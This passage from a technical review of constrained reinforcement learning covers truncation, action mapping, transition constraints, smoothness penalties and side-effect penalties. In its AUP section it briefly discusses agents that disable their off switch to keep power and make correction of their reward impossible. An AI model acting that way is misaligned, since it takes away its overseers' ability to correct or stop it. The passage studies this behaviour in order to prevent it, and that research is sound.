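Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026), in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, point out another weakness of projection. Some algorithms improve a policy by following the slope of the estimated value with respect to the action. When the proposed torque is beyond the edge, changing it does not change the applied torque, so the slope is zero and gives no direction for improving the policy. Stolz and colleagues prefer truncation, and tested how much it matters to use the correct log densities and entropy.

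Exact formulas like those in the example exist when each dimension of the action has its own separate range. If the limits on different dimensions interact, the safe set may be a polytope (a region with flat sides), and the probability inside it has no simple formula. Earlier work on truncation used the figures for the full distribution instead. Stolz and colleagues approximated the polytope with a box that fits inside it or with the smallest box that encloses it, or took a weighted average of the results for the two boxes.

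They also needed an efficient way to draw actions. In our example, resampling takes 1.46 draws on average when the mean is 0, but about 32,000 when the mean is 5. Their program therefore stops after 100 failed draws and switches to a random walk inside the safe set, which takes longer per sample but cannot get stuck in a long run of failed draws.

The experiment used three tasks. In Seeker-2D and Seeker-3D, the agent has to reach a goal among obstacles. It receives 100 for arriving, −100 for a collision, and otherwise its progress minus 1. In Quadrotor, it has to hold a drone steady against random disturbances. The agents were trained with PPO and SAC, with ten runs per configuration. The baselines were also truncated policies, but their training used the log densities and entropy of the untruncated distribution. Because the limits apply to the baselines too, the experiment tests only how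 well the agents learn.

In both Seeker tasks, the baselines learned little or nothing. The enclosing box gave the highest returns in Seeker-2D with both algorithms, and in Seeker-3D with SAC. In Quadrotor, the exact formulas for separate ranges did best with PPO and were among the best with SAC, while the corresponding baselines failed. The baseline did slightly better than the approximations in only one case, Quadrotor using PPO with polytopes. Stolz and colleagues plot learning curves instead of tabulating final returns, but the gaps in the Seeker tasks are clear.

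It is less clear how accurate the correction has to be. In a separate test with thousands of truncated distributions, the enclosing box gave the largest errors in three or more dimensions and the weighted average gave the smallest. The enclosing box still often led to better training. Stolz and colleagues suggest that very small safe sets make the calculation unstable, so that overestimating the probability inside them helps. For polytopes, then, making some correction seems more important than making the most accurate one. Stolz and colleagues did not train agents with projection or replacement, so the experiment does not show that truncation is better than those methods.

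### Mapping every action into the safe set

Another approach is to transform every draw into the safe set. For the range −1 to 1, a simple map is a = tanh(u), where u is an unbounded draw. The density of a is the density of u divided by the slope of the map, 1 − a². If u has a standard normal distribution, the density of a is 0.40 at 0 and rises to a peak of 0.77 near each edge. The log density is exact as long as the program includes the slope. A normalizing flow chains several invertible maps and corrects for the slope of each.

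*Reverse Flow Matching* (2026) recommends the tanh map for newer policies that gradually turn random noise into an action. Earlier methods truncated the noise, which can disrupt this process and lead to worse behaviour. The tanh map is enough when the safe range is the same in every state, but obstacles and similar hazards require a map that changes with the state.

In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Normalizing Flow Policies*, Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2024) build such maps by hand. Their agent has to reach a series of goals on a plane without hitting obstacles or letting its battery fall below 20%. One map pulls the agent's movements towards the nearest charging station as the battery runs down. A second map then fits the result into a rectangle of movements that avoid a collision. Because each map has a known purpose, the designer can plot the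 distribution after each one and see why the agent moved as it did.

Rietz and colleagues compared this agent with three SAC agents: one without constraints, one with a fixed penalty of 100 for violations, and one with learned penalties. Over three runs, the flow agent learned the task as quickly as the unconstrained agent and had almost no violations at any point in training. Both penalty agents often violated the constraints early in training. The agent with learned penalties approached the best return only at the end of training, and the agent with the fixed penalty never approached it.

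The order of the maps matters when constraints conflict, because only the last map's constraint is certain to be met. The final action can violate the first constraint even when some actions satisfy both, although Rietz and colleagues say that it satisfies both whenever that is possible. Suppose the first map produces movements between 0.5 and 1, and the second constraint permits only movements between −0.6 and 0.6. Movements from 0.5 to 0.6 satisfy both constraints. But if the second map is 0.6 tanh(u), where u is the first map's output, the final movements lie between 0.28 and 0.46 and all violate the first constraint.

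Hand-built maps also require safe sets with simple shapes, such as boxes and ellipsoids. *FlowPG* (2024) learns the flow instead. It had far fewer violations than the previous best method and trained faster, but the paper does not claim that it eliminates them. Rietz and colleagues point out that it also needs a large collection of safe actions for each state before training.

In *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints*, Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues (2024) train two networks. The first turns a state and a vector z into an action. Before the agent starts on its task, this network learns to spread its actions evenly over the safe set, using a program called a feasibility model to check them. The second network then learns the task by choosing z. The learning algorithm only needs the log density of z, so it doesn't have to calculate the density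 of the final action.

This design helps when the safe set has separate parts, such as the routes to the left and right of an obstacle. A single normal distribution over z can cover both routes, so the agent can explore each one. But the map is continuous, so some values of z produce unsafe actions between the routes. Theile and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no strict safety guarantee.

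The first test was a simulated robot arm with seven joints and up to 20 obstacles. The feasibility model was exact, and standing still was always safe. Replacing every unsafe action with standing still prevented all violations, but the arm hardly learned at first. Resampling made training unstable. Projection and action mapping both learned faster than plain PPO or PPO with a learned penalty, and action mapping had fewer violations than projection. The best agent used action mapping and replaced the few remaining unsafe actions with standing still, and it had no violations.

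The second test was a flight-planning task for an aircraft that cannot stop. Its approximate feasibility model checked 64 points along each planned curve. Action mapping clearly outperformed projection. With 4 points, action mapping did only slightly better than plain SAC, and increasing the number beyond 32 helped little. Each configuration had three runs.

On the arm, training took 11.6 hours with plain PPO, 16.8 hours with action mapping (including 5.5 hours for the first network) and 23.5 hours with projection. Choosing an action on a graphics processor took 0.9 milliseconds with plain PPO, 1.5 with action mapping and 7.2 with projection.

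### Computing the safe set

None of these methods can guarantee safety unless someone can compute the safe actions in every state the agent might reach. Krasowski and colleagues count an action as safe only if every state it could lead to is safe and has at least one safe action. The second condition is needed because a car may still be on the road but moving too fast for the next bend.

In an edge cell on the slippery version of the cliff grid, the agent can slide into the cliff when it chooses "left" or "right", so only "up" is safe. In the start cell, it can slide into the cliff even when it chooses "up", so the only safe action is "left", which keeps it walking into the wall until it happens to slide upwards. A designer who didn't know about the sliding would forbid "down" on the edge and "right" at the start, and the agent would still fall.

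For physical systems, the program needs a model that covers every disturbance the agent could meet. The model can be simpler than the real system if it errs on the side of caution, but then the program also forbids some safe actions. The calculation can require a lot of computing power. According to Krasowski and colleagues, one standard method, Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs reachability analysis, becomes impractical when the state has more than four dimensions. Other methods scale better but handle fewer shapes of safe set.

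Learned penalties don't need a safe set, only a measurement of the cost when it occurs. However, the agent may have to exceed the limit many times before the penalty is large enough to prevent further violations. In the flight-planning task, a learned penalty reduced violations slightly and stopped the agent from learning the task at all. That task was a difficult test for penalties because every violation ended the episode. On the robot arm, a learned penalty reduced violations without much effect on the reward. Early violations may not matter in simulation, but a physical robot may need other protection as well.

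Some limits, such as a limit of 10% on the share of steps spent on the edge, do not define a safe set for each state. The designer could add a running count to the state and forbid the agent from stepping onto the edge once it has used up its allowance. The battery level in the task by Rietz and colleagues works this way. But this makes the limit stricter, because it then applies to every run instead of to the average.

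## Attaching costs to transitions between states and actions

Masking or correcting actions requires knowing which actions are safe in every state. With a transition constraint, the designer instead puts a cost on what an action leads to, and the costs determine which actions the agent may use. De Cooman and Suykens had control engineering in mind, where designers often limit sudden changes in the state or the controls to make a system smoother and more comfortable to use.

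Let c(s,a,s') be the cost of moving from s to s' by taking action a. The mean cost of the pair (s,a) is

c̄(s,a) = Σ τ(s'|s,a)c(s,a,s')

where the sum runs over the next states s'. The average transition constraint is

p(s,a)c̄(s,a) ≤ 0 for every s and a

Because a density can't be negative, this constraint holds only if either the mean cost is zero or less, or the agent never takes that action in that state. A mean cost of 0.001 therefore rules out a pair as completely as one of 1,000. Under a budget constraint, the agent could offset a pair's positive mean cost with lower costs elsewhere, but here the constraint applies to each pair separately.

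To tolerate a mean cost of up to κ, the designer has to subtract κ from the cost beforehand. Suppose sliding into the cliff costs 1, every other move costs 0, and κ is 0.1. The adjusted costs are then 0.9 for sliding into the cliff and −0.1 for any other move. The constraint allows exactly the actions with at most a 10% chance of ending in the cliff.

### A penalty with no fixed size

The constraint brings a multiplier r_C(s,a) ≥ 0 for each pair into the value program, and the changed reward is

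r(s,a) − r_C(s,a)c(s,a,s')

The limit is zero, so the objective of the value program gains no extra term.

Suppose that in a single decision the first action earns 1 and has a mean cost of 0.2, while the second earns 0.4 and has no cost. With a multiplier of x, the first action's changed reward is 1 − 0.2x. The value program minimises the larger of this and 0.4, so every x from 3 upwards is optimal. If the mean cost were 0.002, x would have to be at least 300. In both cases the penalty must reduce the first action's reward by at least 0.6, so the scale of the cost cancels out.

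The scale of the costs can still matter during training. If the program updates the multiplier by plain gradient steps, the multiplier grows at a rate proportional to the cost. If the cost is 100 times smaller, the multiplier grows 100 times more slowly and must reach a value 100 times as large, so the agent could need 10,000 times as many steps to stop taking the action.

With action density bounds, the changed reward left the actions tied, so a policy could break the bounds and still be greedy. Here the actions tie only at x = 3, and with any larger multiplier the permitted action is the only greedy one. The constraint amounts to a list of forbidden pairs, so a deterministic policy can be optimal, and methods that learn only values are enough. De Cooman and Suykens use such a method when they test the constraint on ridges in the cliff grid.

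For the pairs that the optimal policy uses, the average penalty is zero, because either the constraint has slack and the multiplier is zero, or the constraint is tight and the mean cost is zero. The adjusted values in visited states therefore equal the constrained agent's expected return, as they did with the refund for action density bounds.

A designer who knows the transition probabilities could calculate c̄(s,a) in advance and mask every state-action pair with a positive mean cost, without any multiplier. The learned penalty is useful when the probabilities are unknown. It also helps the agent avoid dead ends, which are states where every action has a positive mean cost. The multipliers lower the value of such a state until the agent stops going there. If a run can start in a dead end, no policy satisfies the constraint.

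### Rare but costly transitions

An average can hide a rare disaster. Suppose that moving right along the edge has a 5% chance of ending in the cliff, and that the designer assigns a cost of 10 to falling and −1 to every other outcome. The mean cost is

0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.45

so the agent may move right, however often it does so. With these two costs, the constraint permits any action whose chance of falling is at most 1/11, or about 9%. The size of an individual cost thus matters after all, because the costs of different outcomes set the odds at which the constraint accepts a bad one.

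De Cooman and Suykens give a stricter version in an appendix, the immediate transition constraint:

p(s,a)τ(s'|s,a)c(s,a,s') ≤ 0 for every s, a and s'

This applies to every possible outcome separately. In the example, the product for falling is positive whenever the agent moves right, so the agent is never allowed to move right on the edge. The result would be the same with any other positive probability and cost in place of the 5% and the 10.

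The immediate form suits outcomes that must never happen, but it can easily forbid too much. If random disturbances are unbounded, as with normally distributed noise, every action may have a tiny chance of a costly outcome, and then no policy satisfies the constraint. The designer then has to model the noise as bounded or accept the average form with a small tolerance.

The two forms also need different evidence. A single costly transition proves that an action violates the immediate form, but observing none is only weak evidence that the action complies, since 20 trials have a 36% chance of missing an event with a 5% probability. One costly transition doesn't show whether an action violates the average form, so the program needs enough trials to estimate the mean cost.

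### Costs that depend on the next action

To limit changes in the controls, the cost has to depend on two successive actions. De Cooman and Suykens write it as c(s,a,s',a'), where a' is the action taken in s', and require

p(s,a)τ(s'|s,a)π(a'|s')c(s,a,s',a') ≤ 0

for every combination. This is again an immediate constraint, so it forbids every costly pair of successive actions that the policy could produce.

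The constraint is nonlinear in the density program used so far, because the policy there is itself a ratio of unknowns, π(a'|s') = p(s',a')/d(s'), and the constraint multiplies one unknown density by another. De Cooman and Suykens therefore use a different linear program, which evaluates a fixed policy. This makes π(a'|s') a known number, so the constraint is linear again. An outer loop then improves the policy, and the two steps alternate.

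When the policy is fixed, so are its densities, and the evaluation program can't adjust anything to satisfy the constraint. If the policy breaks it, the multipliers grow without limit, but De Cooman and Suykens point out that the direction of growth is still useful, because it lowers the reward for the offending transitions before the next improvement of the policy. The changed reward is

r(s,a) − Σ π(a'|s')r_C(s,a,s',a')c(s,a,s',a')

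where the sum runs over the next actions, and the result is averaged over the next states.

This reward assigns the penalty for a transition to the earlier action. Suppose the agent has only one action, x, in a first state. It leads to a second state, where action A gives a reward of 1 and action B gives none. Taking A straight after x has a positive cost, so the agent must take B. But because the penalty is assigned to x, A still has a higher adjusted value than B in the second state. De Cooman and Suykens conclude in their proof that the best policy is greedy with respect to its own adjusted values, but in this example it is not. Their formula for improving the policy includes a term that penalizes A for following x. They drop this term from the proof because it is zero for every action the policy takes, but it is not zero for A. A program has to keep the term to find the right policy.

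When a constraint depends on the previous action, a policy that sees only the current state has to satisfy it whatever the previous action was. Suppose the agent must never reverse direction, and it sometimes enters a cell moving right and sometimes moving left. The policy can't choose "left" or "right" in that cell, because either could reverse the agent's last move.

Adding the previous action to the state solves both problems. The cost then depends only on the enlarged state and the current action, so the ordinary average constraint can handle it. The agent can also use its previous action to keep moving in the same direction. On the cliff grid, this turns 37 states into at most 148. De Cooman and Suykens test only the average form of the transition constraint, so there is no experimental evidence on how well agents train with the other two forms.

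### Penalties for jerky control

A policy that draws each torque from a normal distribution cannot strictly limit the change between successive torques, because any torque can follow any other. Researchers working on smooth control mostly use fixed penalties, which discourage large changes without ruling them out.

Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a widely used pair of penalties called CAPS. Writing μ(s) for the action that the policy network outputs in state s, the training objective becomes

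J − λ_T ‖μ(sₜ) − μ(sₜ₊₁)‖ − λ_S ‖μ(sₜ) − μ(s̄ₜ)‖

J is the usual objective, and s̄ₜ is the state with a little random noise added. The temporal penalty, with weight λ_T, discourages changing the action from one step to the next. The spatial penalty, with weight λ_S, discourages different actions in similar states, so that a small measurement error doesn't change the action much.

Both penalties are part of the policy's training objective rather than the reward. Training can therefore reduce them by adjusting the network directly, without the agent first having to learn from experience how jerky actions affect the return. But the value estimates don't include the penalties, so the agent doesn't plan ahead to avoid situations where it will have to change its action suddenly.

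Mysore and colleagues also proposed a smoothness score, which averages the frequencies in the control signal, weighting each by its amplitude. A lower score means smoother control, but scores from different tasks are not comparable. They tested four learning algorithms on four simulated tasks, with 11 agents for each combination, and CAPS lowered the average score in all 16 combinations. On a pendulum task, CAPS reduced the reward with three of the four algorithms because the agents reached the goal more slowly. On a four-legged walking task, the average reward rose with all four, though rewards varied a lot between agents.

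They then flew a small drone whose controller had to match the rotation speed the pilot commanded. The comparison included Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller with a carefully engineered reward, and a conventional feedback (PID) controller. Results for the learned controllers with penalties are averages over ten agents. Smoothness scores are in thousandths.

| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | Smoothness score |
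|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.30 |
| Temporal penalty only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| Spatial penalty only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| Both (CAPS) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

CAPS used 79% less current than Neuroflight, but its tracking error was almost twice as large. Mysore and colleagues considered that error acceptable for flight. All ten CAPS agents were fit to fly, whereas only a few Neuroflight agents had been, and the table shows the best of those. CAPS also had a much simpler reward, so the penalties may not account for the whole difference. The two rows with a single penalty test the penalties more directly, and they suggest that both were needed.

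An alternative to penalties is to train without them and smooth the network's output with a filter. Mysore and colleagues tried this on a simple tracking task. Some filters caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and one led to a complete loss of control, because the network had learned to control a system that responded immediately. Training with the filter in place requires adding the recent history to the state. This approach worked on simple tasks but not on the drone.

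### How much smoothing costs

Later work has mostly tried to get the same smoothness while losing less reward. *L2C2* (2022) warns that too much regularisation in CAPS may prevent the agent from learning the best policy, since the temporal penalty links the actions of an entire run. Its method compares actions only within a smaller neighbourhood, whose size depends on how far the state moved in the last step. Grad-CAPS penalises changes in the action's rate of change, which lets the action move steadily. ASAP pulls each action towards the one predicted from the previous state, and LipsNet++ limits how sensitive the network is to its input.

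Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the temporal penalty is enough on its own. The usual objection is that it only compares states that follow each other, so the policy could still react strongly to measurement noise. They prove that it also has an indirect effect on other states. Let L_T be the mean squared difference between successive actions, and L_S the mean squared difference between the actions of two states drawn independently from those that lead to the same next state. Then

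L_S ≤ 2L_T

When two states lead to the same next state, the penalty pulls their actions towards the same next action. Suppose two equally likely states lead to a state where the torque is 0.2, and their own torques are 0 and 0.4. Each differs from 0.2 by 0.2, so L_T, the mean squared difference between consecutive actions, is 0.04. Two independent draws pick different states half the time, so L_S, the mean squared difference between the two drawn states' actions, is half of 0.4², or 0.08, which is exactly the theorem's limit. The theorem doesn't cover nearby states that lead to different next states. Ahn and colleagues assume that nearby states often lead to the same next states, and their measurements mostly support this.

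Their method, CATS, starts the weight of the temporal penalty at zero and raises it steadily throughout training, so the agent can learn the task before it has to act smoothly. They compared it with the other methods on five simulated tasks, using PPO and SAC, with ten runs of each. CATS lowered the smoothness score by 63% on average compared with no penalty. The table shows results for a four-legged robot (Ant) and a two-legged one (Walker).

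| Method | Ant with SAC: return | Smoothness score | Walker with PPO: return | Smoothness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3,656 | 2.29 | 3,510 | 1.68 |
| CAPS | 3,482 | 2.26 | 3,626 | 0.51 |
| *L2C2* | 2,927 | 2.28 | 3,342 | 1.74 |
| Grad-CAPS | 3,609 | 1.94 | 3,384 | 0.63 |
| ASAP | 3,588 | 1.38 | 3,754 | 0.49 |
| LipsNet++ | 4,283 | 2.26 | 2,344 | 0.99 |
| CATS | 4,251 | 0.56 | 4,071 | 0.41 |

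The returns are uncertain by several hundred points, so the table doesn't show that CATS improves them. The gain in smoothness on Ant is much clearer. However, Ahn and colleagues tuned only CATS and LipsNet++ for this comparison and took the settings for the other four methods from the ASAP paper, which probably favours CATS.

The tests of the rising weight are more convincing because they change only one thing. On Ant with SAC, applying the final weight from the start gave a smoother policy (0.29) but a return of only 2,572. Applying half the final weight throughout gave about the same smoothness as CATS (0.53) and a return of 3,129. CATS had the highest return in five of six such comparisons. A designer who needs a heavy fixed penalty may therefore lose less reward by introducing it gradually, if jerky behaviour early in training does no harm.

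Ahn and colleagues also tested the policies on a real robot arm, with one policy per method. Without a penalty, the arm got within 10 centimetres of its target and stayed there for a second in 8% of 36 attempts, although it had always done so in simulation. It succeeded in 50% with CAPS and 72% with CATS. In ten attempts per method at placing a cube, the arm succeeded four times without a penalty, six with CAPS and five with CATS, but ten attempts are too few to separate the methods. On the arm, the policy trained with only the temporal penalty was about as smooth as the CAPS policy, whereas on the drone such a policy had been about seven times rougher. The robots differ, and the weight wasn't raised gradually in the drone test, so it is still unclear when a designer can leave out the spatial penalty.

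Designers can also put the smoothness penalty in the reward. *Athena-WBC* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, found that this limited how well the robot tracked the movements it was supposed to copy, but that training for tracking alone did not give usable control. Ahn and colleagues cite earlier findings that a penalty in the reward can even increase oscillation when the task rarely gives rewards. *Athena-WBC* also compared controllers on 4,319 movement clips. Without smoothing, the actions had more high-frequency energy than a baseline controller's on 4,309 clips. CAPS reduced this jitter but brought it below the baseline's level on only 584 clips. CAPS gave the best tracking, while Grad-CAPS removed jitter more consistently.

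It is also unclear why the penalties work. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) suggests that some excellent earlier results came indirectly from smoothing the value estimates. *POISE* (2026) acts on the value estimates directly, by regularising how their slope with respect to the action varies.

None of these penalties limits the largest change. A mean squared change of 0.01 could come from a change of 0.1 at every step or from a jump of 1 every hundred steps. If a sudden jump could break a motor, the designer can let the agent choose the change in torque from a range of −0.1 to 0.1 and add the current torque to the state. The policy then can't produce a larger jump, whatever the reward.

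### Charging for lost possibilities

The methods so far require the designer to know which transitions are bad. Research on side effects tries to avoid this requirement by penalizing the agent for what it can no longer do after an action. For example, an agent has to go from A to G on this small grid, at a cost of 1 per step, with a vase at V.

```
A  V  G
.  .  .
```

The direct route takes two steps and breaks the vase. The route along the bottom row takes four. The reward doesn't depend on the vase, so an ordinary agent breaks it.

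*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) measures how easily the agent can get from one state to another. If N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y, the reachability of y from x is

R(x;y) = the largest expected value of γ_r^N over all policies

where γ_r is a discount factor for reachability. If y is out of reach, N is infinite and the reachability is zero. When γ_r is 1, R is simply the highest probability of ever reaching y. The paper also has a version for problems with too many states to match exactly, in which getting to a similar state earns partial credit.

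Relative reachability compares the agent's state s with a baseline state b, and averages the losses over all states y:

penalty = (1/|S|) Σ max(0, R(b;y) − R(s;y))

where |S| is the number of states. With a stepwise baseline, b is the state the agent would be in if it had done nothing in the last step. The program subtracts this penalty from the reward with a fixed weight β.

On the grid, the agent can be in five cells while the vase is intact and in six once it is broken, which makes 11 states. If we treat G as an ordinary cell and set γ_r to 1, the agent can reach all 11 before it breaks the vase and only six afterwards. The penalty for breaking the vase is therefore 5/11, or about 0.45, and walking around it incurs no penalty. The detour adds two steps, so the agent takes it if β is above 4.4. With γ_r below 1, even harmless steps incur a small penalty, because each one takes the agent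 further from some states.

The formula penalises breaking later vases less than breaking the first. If we ignore the agent's position, n vases have 2ⁿ possible combinations of intact and broken. Breaking the first removes half of these, the second a quarter and the third an eighth. The penalty for the tenth is only 1/1,024, so an agent with a good reason to break a few vases has little incentive to spare the rest.

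### Abilities in place of states

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) replaces reachability with the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer picks several auxiliary rewards. For each one, Q_i(s,a) is the highest return the agent could get on that reward after taking action a in state s. If a₀ is a baseline action, such as doing nothing, the agent trains on

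r(s,a) − λ Σ |Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,a₀)| / Σ Q_i(s,a₀)

where both sums run over the auxiliary rewards. The method is called attainable utility preservation, or AUP. The denominator makes the penalty a share of the agent's present abilities, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes it as one natural choice when the auxiliary rewards are positive.

Reachability is a special case of attainable utility. If an auxiliary reward gives 1 − γ for every step in y, and the agent can stay there, its best return from x is the expected value of γ^N, which equals R(x;y). If there is one such reward for every combination of vases, breaking any vase halves the agent's current total attainable utility. The denominator therefore keeps the penalty from shrinking as more vases break.

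AUP penalises gains in attainable return as well as losses. Suppose the attainable returns on three auxiliary rewards are 10, 8 and 2 if the agent does nothing. An action that lowers the 8 to 4 incurs a penalty of 4/20, or 0.2 before weighting, and so does an action that raises the 2 to 6. Relative reachability would penalise only the loss. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, penalising both helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular abilities. For example, an agent that disables its off switch usually becomes better able to pursue most goals, so AUP penalises this while a measure of losses alone does not. However, AUP also discourages gains that the designer would welcome.

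Preserving the agent's abilities matters because the designer may have written the wrong reward. The 2019 paper treats reward design as a repeated game in which the designer can correct the reward after seeing what the agent does. A correction is useless if the agent has already made the right goal unattainable. Nobody knows in advance what that goal is, but an agent that stays able to pursue many goals will often stay able to pursue the right one.

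The main evidence comes from gridworlds. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis that includes the AUP work, reports that randomly generated auxiliary rewards were enough to make the agent both cautious and effective, which is surprising because random rewards contain no information about the right goal. Variants of AUP also compared favourably with a method that preserves reachability, after a broad search over settings and separate tests with parts of the method removed. Each environment is deliberately simple and tests for a particular incentive. The results therefore show that the penalty can remove that incentive, but not that random rewards would cover everything that matters in a large environment.

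### Where side-effect penalties fail

Comparing each action with doing nothing for a single step leaves a loophole. Suppose the agent pushes the vase so that it will fall unless the agent catches it at the next step. An agent pursuing any of the auxiliary rewards could still catch it, so the push hardly changes the attainable returns, and the penalty is small. If the agent then does nothing, the vase breaks, but the penalty is zero because doing nothing is the baseline action. To close the loophole, a program could compare what would remain if the agent did nothing for a long time after the push with what would remain if it had done nothing from the start. That requires a model that predicts much further ahead.

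AUP has a different problem if it compares the agent's abilities with those it would have in a world where it had never acted. For example, an agent's task might be to take a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Once the vase would have broken, AUP penalizes the agent at every step, because the rescue has changed its abilities relative to that world. The agent can stop the penalty by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. With the stepwise comparison, AUP penalizes the rescue only once.

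Both kinds of comparison also assume that doing nothing is harmless. In a moving car, doing nothing may mean driving into a wall. AUP then penalizes the agent for steering away, because steering preserves many abilities that the agent would lose by doing nothing. The designer therefore has to know something about what is safe in order to choose a safer baseline, such as braking.

The weight λ has the usual problems of a fixed penalty, and if it is too high, the agent does nothing, since the baseline action is never penalised. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adjusts λ while the agent is running, using conformal methods, which are statistical techniques that set a threshold from past results. This guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, so the designer can specify an acceptable rate instead of a weight, much as with a learned penalty. The method also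 allows scores other than attainable returns. But someone presumably has to recognise undesirable outcomes when they occur, which gives up part of the original aim of avoiding harms that nobody had thought to describe.

The loss of reachability could also be the cost in a transition constraint. With a tolerance of 0.1, the agent could not break the vase on the small grid, however much time that saved. In the example with many vases, the same tolerance would protect the first three, where the costs of breaking them are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, but allow the agent to break the fourth, where the cost is 1/16. Dividing the loss by what the agent can still reach, as AUP does, would protect them all.

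## How much task reward the limits cost

A limit lowers the achievable reward whenever the best unconstrained policy would break it. A designer who knows the transition probabilities can calculate the loss before training by solving the density program with and without the limit and comparing the optimal rewards. On a small grid, counting steps is enough to find the loss. The constrained solution also gives a multiplier for each limit, which measures how much reward the designer would gain by loosening that limit slightly.

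### The price of an action density bound

As with a budget, the multiplier r_U(s,a) is the gain in average reward per unit added to the right-hand side of the constraint p(s,a) ≤ d(s)π_U(a|s). Raising π_U(a|s) by a small amount δ adds d(s)δ to that side, so the average reward rises by about

d(s) × r_U(s,a) × δ

Similarly, raising a lower bound by δ lowers the average reward by about d(s)r_L(s,a)δ. Dividing the change in average reward by 1 − γ gives the change in expected return. In the one-step choice with a cap of 0.7, d(s) and r_U are both 1, so raising the cap to 0.8 should raise the expected reward by 0.1, and it does rise, from 0.7 to 0.8.

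A limit in a rarely visited state reduces average reward only slightly, because its effect is multiplied by d(s). Suppose a cap has a multiplier of 5 in each of two states, and the agent spends half its time in one and 1% in the other. Raising the cap by 0.1 would increase average reward by about 0.25 in the first state and 0.005 in the second. A designer can therefore be strict about rare emergencies without giving up much average reward.

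But a state may be rare because of the limit itself. Suppose again that the agent can take a guaranteed 0.5 and stop before the capped choice. With a cap of 0.4, the choice is worth only 0.4, so the agent takes the 0.5 and never reaches the capped state. Raising the cap gains nothing until it reaches 0.5. Above that, expected reward rises by as much as the cap does, so raising the cap from 0.4 to 0.8 gains 0.3 in total.

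For budgets and visitation density bounds, the reward gained per unit of loosening never rises as the designer loosens the limit, because the optimum of a linear program is a concave function of its right-hand sides. The gain from a large loosening is therefore at most the current rate times the size of the change. This guarantee doesn't extend to action density bounds, where the limit multiplies an unknown density, so the designer has to solve the program again to evaluate a large change.

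### Counting steps on the cliff grid

Without discounting, the return on the cliff grid is minus the number of steps. The route along the edge takes 13 steps, the route one row higher takes 15, and the route along the top takes 17. If the agent must never enter certain unstable cells, the return it loses is the number of extra steps in the shortest remaining route.

| Closed cells | Shortest route | Cost of the limit |
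|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 0 |
| One edge cell | 15 | 2 |
| All ten edge cells | 15 | 2 |
| One edge cell and the cell above it | 17 | 4 |
| The cell above the start | none | infeasible |

Closing one edge cell lowers the task reward by 2, because the agent has to step up and come down again. Closing the other nine as well doesn't lower it any further. With all ten closed, reopening any one cell gains nothing, although reopening all of them gains 2. The designer therefore can't find how much reward a set of limits takes away by removing each limit on its own and adding up the gains.

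We can also calculate how many steps an action density bound adds. Suppose that in the cell above the start, the agent may choose "right" with a probability of at most 0.7. It loses the fewest steps if it chooses "left" the rest of the time, because it then walks into the wall, loses one step and chooses again. The agent needs 1/0.7, or about 1.43, choices on average to get past this cell, so the bound adds about 0.43 steps on average.

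The formula for how fast task reward changes with the cap also works here, with the expected number of visits in place of d(s). In this cell, "right" has a value of −12 and "left" has a value of −13.43, so the multiplier is the difference, 1.43. The agent visits the cell 1.43 times on average, so the rate is 1.43 × 1.43, or about 2.04. Raising the cap from 0.70 to 0.71 should therefore save about 0.02 steps, which matches the exact figure (1/0.70 − 1/0.71).

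### When a fixed penalty is enough

Instead of closing an unstable edge cell, the designer could subtract a fixed penalty c each time the agent enters it. The direct route then returns −13 − c and the detour returns −15. The agent enters the cell in every run if c is below 2 and never enters it if c is above 2. A penalty of 1.9 leads to the same behaviour as no penalty, so the designer can't tell from watching the agent that the penalty is almost high enough. Penalties of 3 and 3,000 lead to equally short and equally safe routes on this grid.

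But the threshold depends on the rest of the task. If all ten edge cells carry the penalty, 0.2 per cell is enough, because the direct route passes through all of them. A designer might set the penalty to 1 per cell and find that the agent avoids the edge. If engineers then repair nine of the cells and the designer removes their penalties, the agent will return to the direct route and cross the one cell that is still unstable.

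Rescaling the task reward has a similar effect. If each step subtracts 10 from the reward instead of 1, the detour subtracts 20, and a penalty of 3 no longer keeps the agent out. A constraint still allows the same policies because it doesn't depend on the reward. The ideal multiplier rises from 2 to 20 without the designer changing anything, though training may take longer to reach it.

A fixed penalty works here because the designer wants the agent never to enter the cell. If one entry in every ten runs were acceptable, the best return would be −14.8, which the agent would get by taking the direct route 10% of the time. As in the two-state chain, no fixed penalty reliably produces that mix of routes.

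*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found much the same in a simulated drone task, where the agent learned from recorded data. It tested five fixed weights under three cost limits. With three of the weights, the agent exceeded every limit by at least 88%. With the other two, it used at most 8% of the permitted cost and gave up reward as a result. The paper's method adjusts how often it uses each of the same five weights during training. With this method, the agent used 23%, 36% and 85% of the permitted cost as the limit was loosened, and balanced reward and cost better than with the fixed weights.

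### Penalties and random behaviour

Many training methods also reward the agent for acting randomly, which changes how large a penalty has to be. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, study an agent that maximises

return + α × (discounted entropy) − p × (discounted failures)

where the temperature α sets the value of randomness and p is a fixed penalty for failure.

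As with KL regularisation, the best policy gives every action some probability, so no finite penalty rules out failure. If two actions differ only in an immediate penalty p, the odds that the agent picks the safe one are e^(p/α) to 1, where α is the temperature. With p = 10, the odds are about 22,000 to 1 at a temperature of 1, but only about 7 to 1 at a temperature of 5. To keep failures equally unlikely, the designer has to raise the penalty in proportion to the temperature.

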